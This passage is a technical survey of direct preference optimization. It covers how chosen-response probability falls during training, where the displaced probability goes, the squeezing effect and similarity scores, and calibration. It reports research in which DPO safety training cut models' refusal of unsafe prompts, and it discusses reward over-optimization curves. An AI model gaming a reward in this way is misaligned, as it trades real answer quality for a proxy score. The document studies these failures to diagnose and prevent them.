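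Xu and colleagues found the same reversal in a small language model trained to predict rewards. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. Simulated raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When trained on sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than chance. The three GPT-4 answers split the 70%, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, less often than the single GPT-3.5 answer at 30%. The experiment used only one question, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on which question is used.

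DPO fails in this way only when raters choose among three or more responses. Methods that match the policy's own odds to the raters' preferences can fail even when raters compare only two, because the number of ways to phrase an idea affects its total probability. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible phrasings to one with 100. Preference matching requires each phrasing of the first idea to be 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second, so the first idea gets only 13% of the probability. Under DPO with β = 1, it gets 60% if the reference model gave the two ideas equal total probability. In this example, the reference model, which Xiao and colleagues blame for preference collapse, keeps the number of phrasings from outweighing the raters' preferences.

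## Where displaced probability goes in controlled experiments

DPO's loss can fall while a chosen response becomes less likely, because labelled pairs fix only ratios of probabilities. Whether this happens, and which responses gain probability, depends on how each training step changes the model. The simplest case is a pair of one-word answers.

### One token with free scores

To pick the next token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results to get probabilities. Suppose the chosen response is "No", the rejected one is "Never", and training can adjust each token's score separately. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so the denominator cancels from the margin. One gradient step raises the score of "No" by a, lowers the score of "Never" by a, and leaves the other scores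 unchanged.

No must then become more likely, because its exponentiated score is multiplied by e^a, while the sum over all tokens is multiplied by a weighted average of e^a, e^(−a) and 1, which is smaller. For example, if No, Never and Yes start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a is 0.5, they end at 0.68, 0.15 and 0.17. Tokens other than No and Never gain probability only if Never was more than e^a times as likely as No, and they all gain by the same factor. The same reasoning applies to longer responses that differ only in their last token.

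### A shared hidden state

Real models compute token scores from the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, rather than storing a separate score for each token in each context. A token's score is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's output vector, so changing the hidden state changes all the scores at once.

A model with a two-dimensional hidden state might have the output vectors (1, 1) for No, (1, 2) for Never and (0, −2) for Yes. The margin of No over Never grows fastest when the hidden state moves in the direction of No minus Never, which is (0, −1). Moving one unit in that direction changes the score of No by −1, Never by −2 and Yes by +2. The margin grows by 1, but both labelled answers lose score while Yes gains. If the three answers start out equally likely, No ends with a probability of 0.05, Never with 0.02 and Yes with 0.94.

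In this example, No loses probability straight away only if Never starts less than three times as likely as Yes. If No and Never start at 0.47 each and Yes at 0.06, No rises to 0.49 and then falls to 0.25 over the same unit of movement.

Training also changes the output vectors, which pushes the chosen token up. Razin and colleagues combine the two effects for a single pair of one-token responses. Write W₊ and W₋ for the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, and p₊ and p₋ for their probabilities. Up to a positive factor, the chosen token's log-probability changes at the rate

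U − (1 − p₊ + p₋) W₊·W₋ − Σ_z p_z W_z·(W₊ − W₋),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens z. U is never negative and grows with the squared lengths of the hidden state and of the two output vectors. In the example, with a hidden state of zero, the three terms are 3, −3 and −0.67, so No loses probability. The second term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors. If the hidden state cannot move, only the upward push remains, and the chosen token cannot lose probability.

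A companion formula shows where the probability goes. Each other token's log-probability changes in proportion to W_z·(W₊ − W₋), plus an amount that is the same for all of them. The largest relative gains therefore go to tokens whose vectors point furthest in the direction of W₊ − W₋, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are near-synonyms, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning. For every model and pair that Razin and colleagues examined, the part of this difference perpendicular to the chosen token's vector was larger than the part along it. Because their theory makes the simplifying assumption that hidden states are freely adjustable parameters, they also ran experiments.

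### One prompt and one-word answers

The first experiment used prompts that ask whether a statement is something the model would say. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned three models to answer with a single word, then trained each for 100 DPO steps on one randomly chosen prompt with β = 0.1. They repeated this ten times for each pair of answers and kept only runs in which the loss fell at every step.

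| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
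| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

"Yes" and " Yes" with a leading space are separate tokens with the same meaning, so a shift in probability from one to the other is harmless. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse answers. In the table, catastrophic displacement happened only when the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings.

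Each fall is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish, so the falls look more dramatic than they are. In OLMo-1B, when Yes was preferred to No, the probability of Yes rose by an average of 0.87 in the first five steps and was still 0.18 above its starting point after 100 steps. The fall from 0.96 to 0.27 came after an early peak, and it is not displacement by the paper's definition, which compares the end of training with the beginning.

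A catastrophic shift in probability could also be temporary. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No to Never, Yes had gained 0.40 on average by the fifth step and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight of the runs kept. A model stopped at that point would have been inclined to agree with the statement. Further training shifted the gains to other spellings of No. By step 25, " no" had gained 0.90, and by step 100, " no" and " No" had gained 0.40 and 0.44.

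Razin and colleagues also ran the experiments without the initial fine-tuning, which changed the starting probabilities but not the loss. The chosen token still lost probability in every case. Tokens with the opposite meaning were no longer among those that gained notable probability in OLMo-1B or Llama-3-8B, but they still were in Gemma-2B. When No was preferred over Never in OLMo-1B, the largest fall in No's probability was smaller than with fine-tuning, at 0.13 (from 0.98 to 0.85). The likely reason for these differences is that fine-tuning had taught the models to answer with words drawn at random from short lists such as No, Never, Maybe and Perhaps, so those words were already likely answers when preference training began.

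Replacing DPO with IPO did not prevent the chosen token's probability from falling, even though IPO's loss is minimised at a finite margin. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, while "Yes" and "Sure" gained probability. The falls in the other two models were mostly much smaller, but their learning rate was also ten times lower.

The experiments show that displacement can occur without limited model capacity, many training examples, many output tokens or the initial fine-tuning, which are the causes earlier researchers had proposed. The probability of a chosen token can fall even when an eight-billion-parameter model is trained on only one example.

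### When the responses diverge

Most pairs of responses differ early on, and every later token follows different text in the two responses. The model computes a separate normalising sum for each context, so the sums no longer cancel in the margin. In the rejected response's contexts, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected token without raising that of a chosen token.

The effect on the other tokens follows from the softmax function. A step that lowers the log-probability of a token with probability p lowers that token's score by a(1 − p), where a is the step size, and raises the score of every other token i by a·p_i, where p_i is the probability of token i. The table shows one step with a = 1 for a vocabulary of four tokens.

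| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.09. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which no one labelled. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of B, C and D.

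Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove that, for a classifier with fixed features, the rejected option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains. When one option dominates, all the others tend to lose probability. The effect also tends to be stronger when the rejected option was already unlikely.

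They illustrated this with a simulated classifier of 50 classes. From a flat distribution, pushing one class down spread its probability evenly over the others. In a second simulation, the model gave classes 5 to 11 more probability than the rest, and pushing down class 11, the most likely, mainly raised the probabilities of classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42 instead, which had a probability of about 0.00001, raised class 11's probability a lot and greatly reduced that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 classes, and the vocabularies of language models are far larger.

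### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During training, they measured the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated and scrambled texts. All these probabilities fell, apart from an early rise for chosen responses in some runs. Rejected responses fell faster than their rephrasings, and chosen responses fell more slowly than theirs, so the upward push on chosen responses and the downward push on rejected ones both spread to similar texts.

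To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's most probable next token at each position in the chosen response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). This was faster than the rise for chosen responses in ordinary fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. The most probable tokens do not form a single text, because each is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen response, not from the previous most probable token. The measurement therefore shows that next-token predictions became much sharper, as squeezing predicts, but it does not identify a response that received the probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

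Starting probabilities mattered here too. The longer the researchers fine-tuned a model on chosen responses before DPO, the faster the probability of the tracked responses fell. They attribute this to the model starting DPO with sharper predictions and a lower probability for the rejected responses. When they also fine-tuned on the rejected responses, to make those responses more likely before DPO pushed them down, the probability of other responses fell more slowly.

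This step also improved the answers after DPO. Before DPO, the model that had also learned the rejected responses won only 47% of comparisons with the standard one. After four epochs, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. It had seen twice as much text in fine-tuning, which may have contributed, although the extra text had not helped before DPO.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but often not by enough to prevent squeezing. With β = 0.1, a log-ratio gap of 20 means training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by nearly 500 million, yet the gradient still has about a quarter of its initial strength.

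The downward push may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates it from the upward push on chosen responses and measures the contribution of each. Outside the training distribution, the downward push at first opposed the outcomes that training moved towards, but later helped shape them. The study suggests this may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

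In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reproduced squeezing in a three-class classifier. They first trained it towards class 0 and then pushed class 1 down. Class 2 lost probability along with class 1, and only class 0 gained. They explain this by how training changes the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label. Ordinary training shrinks the gap fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. A downward push reverses the sign of the step, so the gap grows fastest in those same directions.

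Their remedy computes each gradient at a slightly shifted point, which damps this growth if the shift has the right sign. It made chosen responses more likely in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, and it stopped the responses each model was most confident in from gaining probability.

### Why squeezing is not a full explanation

Luo and colleagues treat the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as two names for one phenomenon, but their three-class example has no chosen class whose probability training tries to raise. Razin and colleagues show that when the chosen and rejected tokens are alternatives in the same context and the features are fixed, the upward push on the chosen token always outweighs the squeezing. A classifier of this kind can therefore show squeezing without displacement, but it can never show displacement.

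Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, and argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts differ. That is plausible, but the argument needs another step. Squeezing happens in the rejected response's contexts, while the chosen response's probability depends on predictions in its own contexts. Squeezing can affect those predictions only through shared parameters, so the size of the effect depends on how similarly the model represents the two responses.

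The theories also differ over on-policy responses, which the model generates itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that these reduce squeezing, because a rejected response that the model generated is likely to have already had a high probability under the model. If squeezing were the whole explanation, on-policy data should largely prevent the chosen responses from losing probability. Similarity can still cause displacement, since two responses from the same model are often much alike.

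### Measuring similarity between responses

Razin and colleagues extended their formula to responses of many tokens. Updating the output vectors now has two effects on the chosen response. Hidden states that the chosen response has in common with the rejected one mostly push its probability down, while similarity among its own hidden states mostly pushes it up. The exact weights depend on the model's predictions, and on average more than 69% of them were positive. Setting them all to one gives the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

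CHES = H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖²,

where H₊ is the sum of the hidden states over all positions in the chosen response, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained models on each group separately for one epoch. Displacement was more severe in every higher-scoring group. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and a comparison of only the final hidden states.

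The CHES score depends partly on length. Suppose every hidden state is (1, 0), the chosen response has two tokens and the rejected one has four. The score is 8 − 4 = 4, which predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. Swapping the lengths gives 8 − 16 = −8, which predicts a rise. Real hidden states also tend to point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between responses were positive, so high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. Neither of the two rival measures captures which response is longer, so a simple difference in length might have predicted much of the same pattern.

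When the training data contains many prompts, probability can also move to answers chosen for other prompts. Razin and colleagues prove for one-token answers that training on one prompt also pushes its chosen answer up on other prompts with similar hidden states. That answer can therefore gain probability at the expense of the answers chosen for those prompts, even if the training examples do not contradict each other.

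### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

In the most worrying result, DPO training meant to make models safer made them refuse fewer unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had each model generate two responses to each of about 370 unsafe prompts. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. One epoch of DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

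The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of the dispreferred refusal and, because the two were so similar, of the preferred one too. Some of that probability went to answers that complied with the request, much as Yes had gained probability when a model learned to prefer No to Never. The models had generated all the responses themselves, so on-policy data did not prevent the damage. The size of the drop may partly reflect aggressive training, because Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which the loss still decreased, 50 times the rate in their other DPO experiments.

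Training on only the 5% of preference pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. This increase was larger than the one from adding a likelihood term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again.

Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so a simple rule that discards pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers might achieve much of the same effect. The filtered set also had fewer than 20 pairs, so the models had far less data to learn from. Pairs written by other models and labelled by people caused no displacement either, although training on them used a learning rate five times lower.

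Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, had tried nearly the same rule on a different safety dataset. After DPO on all the pairs, 71.8% of a Llama-2-7B model's responses were safe. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised this to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. The second step lowered the model's helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86. They attribute the safety gains to less noise in the data. Displacement could also explain them, but the safety rates alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

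Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) handle discarded pairs separately in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, because these pairs can contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, selects pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model. It tries small random changes to the model and moves towards those that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO's loss can reward a change that makes both responses less likely, but ComPO does not count such a change as an improvement. Measurements on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement. However, two responses can be equally likely without having similar hidden states, so this is not a direct test of the CHES explanation.

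### Unseen responses under DPO and PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues also built a toy problem small enough to show the probability of every response. It has eight prompts and eight responses, with one correct response for each prompt, and the preference data cover only some of the pairs. They trained a small neural network with DPO and, for comparison, trained a reward model on the same data and then a policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF.

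DPO raised the probability of some responses that appeared in no labelled pair, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also wrongly gave high rewards to some unlabelled responses. But PPO's policy still gave them low probabilities and learned the correct responses, because the KL penalty held it close to the reference model.

The small number of responses in this test favours PPO. The policy samples all eight often enough for the penalty to apply to any that gain probability. A language model can sample only a tiny fraction of its possible responses during training, so the penalty may miss a rare bad one.

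The reward model also overrated unlabelled responses, so DPO's loss alone cannot explain the error. The loss allows displacement, but in these experiments the model's internal geometry, its starting probabilities and the choice of training pairs determined where the probability went.

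## What full training runs show about chosen, rejected and unseen responses

Researchers can track the probability of every possible response in a toy problem, but a language model has far too many, so studies of full training runs measure a small part of the distribution and infer the rest.

### What can be measured

The easiest quantities to measure are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses before and after training. Measuring them on held-out pairs shows whether a change extends beyond the training examples.

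However, labelled responses have almost none of the total probability. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10^−30. Even if training reduced that to zero, all other responses together would gain only about 10^−30. A large fall in a chosen response's log-probability therefore shows that the model's predictions along that text have changed, but it does not prove that the policy has gained off-distribution mass, meaning probability on texts that are unlikely under both the preference data and the reference model. The policy may now favour a rephrasing of the chosen response, or a better answer.

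A more direct test is to sample responses from the trained policy and compute their log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives each of ten ordinary responses a probability of about 0.1 and a strange one a probability of one in a million. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | KL divergence from the reference model | Entropy | Average reference log-probability of the policy's samples |
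|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference model | 0 | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| Always gives the same ordinary response | 2.30 | 0 | −2.30 |
| Gives the strange response 20% of the time | 2.26 | 2.34 | −4.61 |

The policy that repeats one ordinary response and the policy that often gives the strange one have almost the same KL divergence from the reference, but only the strange response is off-distribution. Entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, shows the repetition but not the strange response. The samples' log-probability under the reference shows the strange response, but with real texts it has to be compared at equal length because longer texts are less probable.

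### Chosen responses on held-out data

*DPO-Shift* measured held-out log-probabilities for Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. After DPO, both chosen and rejected test responses were less likely on average. For 71% of the test pairs, a change to the fine-tuned Llama model that made the rejected response less likely would also have made the chosen one less likely. This is expected when the two responses are similar, as in one UltraFeedback pair where both answers are the single word "Female".

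The method multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f, usually a little below 1. If both responses' probabilities are multiplied by c, the margin changes by (1 − f)β ln c, so the loss rises when both shrink by the same factor. With f = 0.95, the model had a perplexity of 4.5 on chosen test responses, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so a typical chosen token was about a quarter as likely after DPO.

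The large difference in likelihood did not produce better answers. On MT-Bench, where another model grades answers out of ten, Llama scored 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen scored 6.88 with both. Lowering f to 0.5 raised the likelihood of chosen responses further but cut the scores to 6.12 for Llama and 6.15 for Qwen. Some settings did beat DPO, such as f = 0.9 for Llama, at 6.74. Models trained with f near 1 also won direct comparisons with DPO, but the judge in those comparisons was given the dataset's reference answer and rewarded closeness to it, a criterion that overlaps with chosen likelihood.

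In the study's ordinary DPO runs, the labelled responses became less likely, which implies that unlabelled responses gained probability. The failure was much clearer with the factor f set to 1.05, when Llama soon produced unreadable text. This is probably because (1 − f) is negative when f is above 1, so the loss falls when both the chosen and the rejected response become less likely.

### Probing a model with unrelated texts

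Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, looked beyond the labelled pairs by tracking a fixed set of other texts. They trained Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, and describe three patterns under DPO:

- Chosen and rejected responses both lost probability while the gap between them grew.
- The most likely next tokens gained probability, as in the squeezing effect.
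- Responses that were already unlikely lost the most.

The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the fine-tuned starting model. Gate-DPO is their own method.

| Measure | DPO | IPO | Gate-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses | −11.90 | −0.95 | +1.17 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 | −9.43 | −7.31 |
| Growth in the gap between them | 14.45 | 8.48 | 8.48 |
| Unrelated texts | −27.55 | −7.82 | −1.42 |

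IPO and Gate-DPO widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses by exactly the same amount, but chosen responses lost probability under IPO and gained it under Gate-DPO. This is an example of likelihood underdetermination in a trained language model, meaning that the size of the gap does not determine how probable the responses themselves are.

The unrelated texts, which include answers to other questions and scrambled words, also lost probability, so the missing probability did not go to them. A good model should give scrambled words very little probability, although Mouiche and Bahi treat the unrelated texts' loss as a sign of unhealthy training. The most likely next tokens gained 5.85 in log-probability but, as in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, this does not show which responses, if any, received the missing probability.

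Gate-DPO weakens the downward push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. It computes the geometric mean s of the token probabilities in the rejected response and multiplies that response's log-ratio by

g = σ(50(s − 0.1)).

When s is 0.2, g is 0.99 and training is almost the same as DPO. When s falls to 0.02, g is 0.02. The margin then grows more slowly as the rejected response becomes less likely, so the loss pushes the chosen response's probability up for longer.

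Gate-DPO raised the probability of chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, but ordinary DPO had not clearly lowered it in all of them. Under ordinary DPO, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses hardly changed in probability on Anthropic-HH (−0.06) and became more likely on UltraFeedback (+1.13). The size of DPO's effect on Pythia is also uncertain, because the chosen log-probability changed by −4.84 in a later experiment in the same paper, instead of −11.90, apparently after the same amount of training.

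Gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons with their ungated versions. These figures come from only 30 prompts, and the judge chose whichever answer was closer in meaning to a reference answer. Many answers from both DPO and Gate-DPO got stuck repeating text, so the win rates are weak evidence of quality.

### Following one unlabelled answer

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tracked a response that was in none of the training pairs. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to calculate 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. Five correct answers that the model was likely to give formed the preferred set, and five incorrect ones formed the dispreferred set. They left the model's most likely answer out of both sets, then trained with DPO and measured that answer's probability.

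The preferred answers became more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted answer also gained probability. This is a direct observation of an unlabelled response, though only for one question. The omitted answer was already the model's most likely one, so its gain is not evidence of off-distribution mass. Jian and colleagues call the gain a failure if the answer is wrong, but if the answer is correct, its probability should rise.

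There is also a proof that when the preferred response loses probability, most of the lost probability goes to the most likely response. The proof assumes that all responses other than the labelled pair and the most likely one together have almost no probability, and that their probabilities hardly change. This assumption fails for long answers, because a huge number of individually unlikely texts can together hold nearly all the probability.

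Their remedy treats fine-tuning and preference training as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The inner one fits the model's main weights to good answers. The outer one trains a small adapter on preferences, and penalises both loss of the inner fit and gradients that favour lowering the rejected response's probability over raising the preferred one's. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen's accuracy was 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 35.4% with DPO added and 49.3% with the bilevel method. For LLaMA-3.2-1B the figures were 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%. Because the bilevel method keeps training on good answers, the gains could come from that extra supervision as well as from less displacement.

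### When chosen responses hold steady

Keeping chosen responses likely does not necessarily keep other good answers likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using eight random seeds. The loss was DPO with log-probabilities averaged per token, plus a supervised term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response.

By the end of training, the average log-probability per token had risen by 0.05 for chosen responses and fallen by 14.2 for rejected ones. A typical rejected token had become more than a million times less likely. The drop for rejected responses accounted for at least 96% of the margin at every checkpoint.

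Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with known correct answers.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in the correct answer's log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Assigning a query to one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The damage was worst on the categorisation task, which had no examples in the preference data, although the data did include tool calls. Partway through training, the model answered about 20% of these queries with a category it had made up, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", up from 0.1% of answers at the first checkpoint. This is among the most direct evidence in these studies of a shift to unseen responses, because it comes from the model's own output. The percentages don't measure probability, though, because the model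 always wrote its most likely next token.

Made-up categories fell back to 11% of answers by the end, while wrong choices among the five real categories continued to rise. Extraction was also missing from the preference data, yet performance on it barely dropped, so a lack of coverage cannot fully explain the damage. The study had no run without the supervised term, so it does not show whether chosen responses would otherwise have lost probability, or which part of the loss caused the damage.

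Log-probabilities from different papers may not be comparable, because they can depend on whether the model's weights were compressed. Yuan measured a final margin of about 7 with the compressed four-bit weights used in training, but only about 3 with the same adapters attached to the uncompressed model.

### Over-optimisation curves

Earlier work compared answer quality with distance from the reference model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimising a policy against the second model too far can lower its gold score, an effect known as over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, their curve for the gold score is

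R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are fitted constants. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and is back to zero at about 55.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own. As the divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with weak penalties peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC and was less prone to over-optimisation.

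The formula from Gao and colleagues had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall, but not this particular formula.

For models of the same size, neither training loss nor accuracy in predicting preferences was clearly related to win rate. This supports the warning by Wills and colleagues against judging a model's responses by its preference accuracy.

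KL divergence reflects unseen responses, unlike the likelihood of chosen responses, but it cannot distinguish a policy that repeats ordinary summaries from one that writes strange ones. The fall in win rates shows that quality declined, but it does not show which kind of change caused the decline.

Later results make it harder to treat distance as a general measure of damage. In Yuan's runs, categorisation was usually worst well before the margin peaked and then partly recovered, while extraction stayed accurate throughout.

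### When lower likelihood accompanies better answers

Rafailov and colleagues also give a reason to expect chosen responses to lose probability even in successful training. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, which raises their probability before preference training begins. If this fine-tuning works perfectly, the chosen responses are like samples from the reference model, and their average log-ratio is

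E_{y∼π_ref} ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and must fall as soon as the policy changes. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 because raters prefer one of them. The average log-ratio is then ½ ln 1.6 + ½ ln 0.4 = −0.22. The average log-probability has fallen even though the two answers still share all the probability.

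In the summarisation runs, win rates at first improved as the probability of held-out chosen responses fell, and declined only after the fall became large. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement in the standard procedure. Their argument is strongest when the reference model closely matches the distribution of chosen responses. It applies less well to the models in *DPO-Shift*, which had been fine-tuned on a different dataset, UltraChat. It also cannot explain why Razin and colleagues saw the probability of chosen responses fall without any initial fine-tuning.

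In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with six settings for each. They compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The models that assigned the highest likelihood to chosen responses did not give the best answers, and neither did those with the largest gaps in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses. A curve fitted the relationship between chosen likelihood and win probability about 25% more closely than a straight line did.

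Across training runs, higher likelihood of the chosen responses was associated with better recall of facts, while slightly lower likelihood was associated with more varied output and better performance on new prompts. Although these are correlations and a reward model judged the answers, they are good evidence that a modest fall in chosen likelihood can be harmless and that maximising this likelihood is the wrong goal.

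Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that the fall has gone too far. One is a drop in entropy over the ten most likely next tokens after an earlier rise. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and the chosen one's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 and then returns to 0.72, because the other token now has a probability of 0.8. The chosen token's probability falls throughout, but entropy starts to drop only when the model begins to favour the other token.

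The other sign is a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens. Unlikely tokens then have more of the probability, and the model may, for example, switch languages in the middle of an answer. This combined probability comes closer to measuring off-distribution mass than chosen likelihood does, although it covers only one token at a time. Squeezing instead raises the probability of the most likely tokens, so chosen likelihood can fall in either case.

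### Fixed data and the model's own samples

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning generates new responses as the policy changes, so it can lower the probability of a bad response that is becoming more likely. This requires a good reward or an effective penalty. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation in policies trained with reinforcement learning too.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* shows how much the KL penalty can matter. The study used the same three sizes of Pythia model and the same summarisation task as Rafailov and colleagues, and trained the models with reinforcement learning on fresh samples. Some runs had a KL penalty, while others had an entropy bonus instead and no reference model in the objective.

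With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10^−6. With the entropy bonus, models of all three sizes over-optimised at this rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at a rate 20 times lower, and its summaries were no better than before reinforcement learning. The smallest model improved at a rate of 10^−7, but it improved about as much without the entropy bonus. Each setting had only one run, which may explain why the middle-sized model was the least stable.

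Fresh samples alone therefore do not keep a policy close to the reference model. The stable runs also used a separate reward model and a penalty computed on the policy's own responses, so comparing them with DPO's over-optimisation on the same task does not isolate the effect of fresh samples. Song and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the penalty in their HyPO experiments, where they added it to DPO's loss and kept the same labelled pairs.

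Using the model's own responses as the labelled pairs did not prevent displacement in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. The models generated those responses before training began, so the experiment does not show what would happen if developers kept collecting and labelling new responses as the policy changed.

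## Calibration before and after preference tuning

To test whether a model is overconfident about facts, researchers ask it questions with known answers and compare its confidence with its accuracy. The probability it gives a labelled response does not show this. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which described how RLHF affected calibration, with the first observation that preference training can spoil a pretrained model's good calibration.

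Developers have mostly not repeated the measurement for later models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the public reports on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests of smaller open models.

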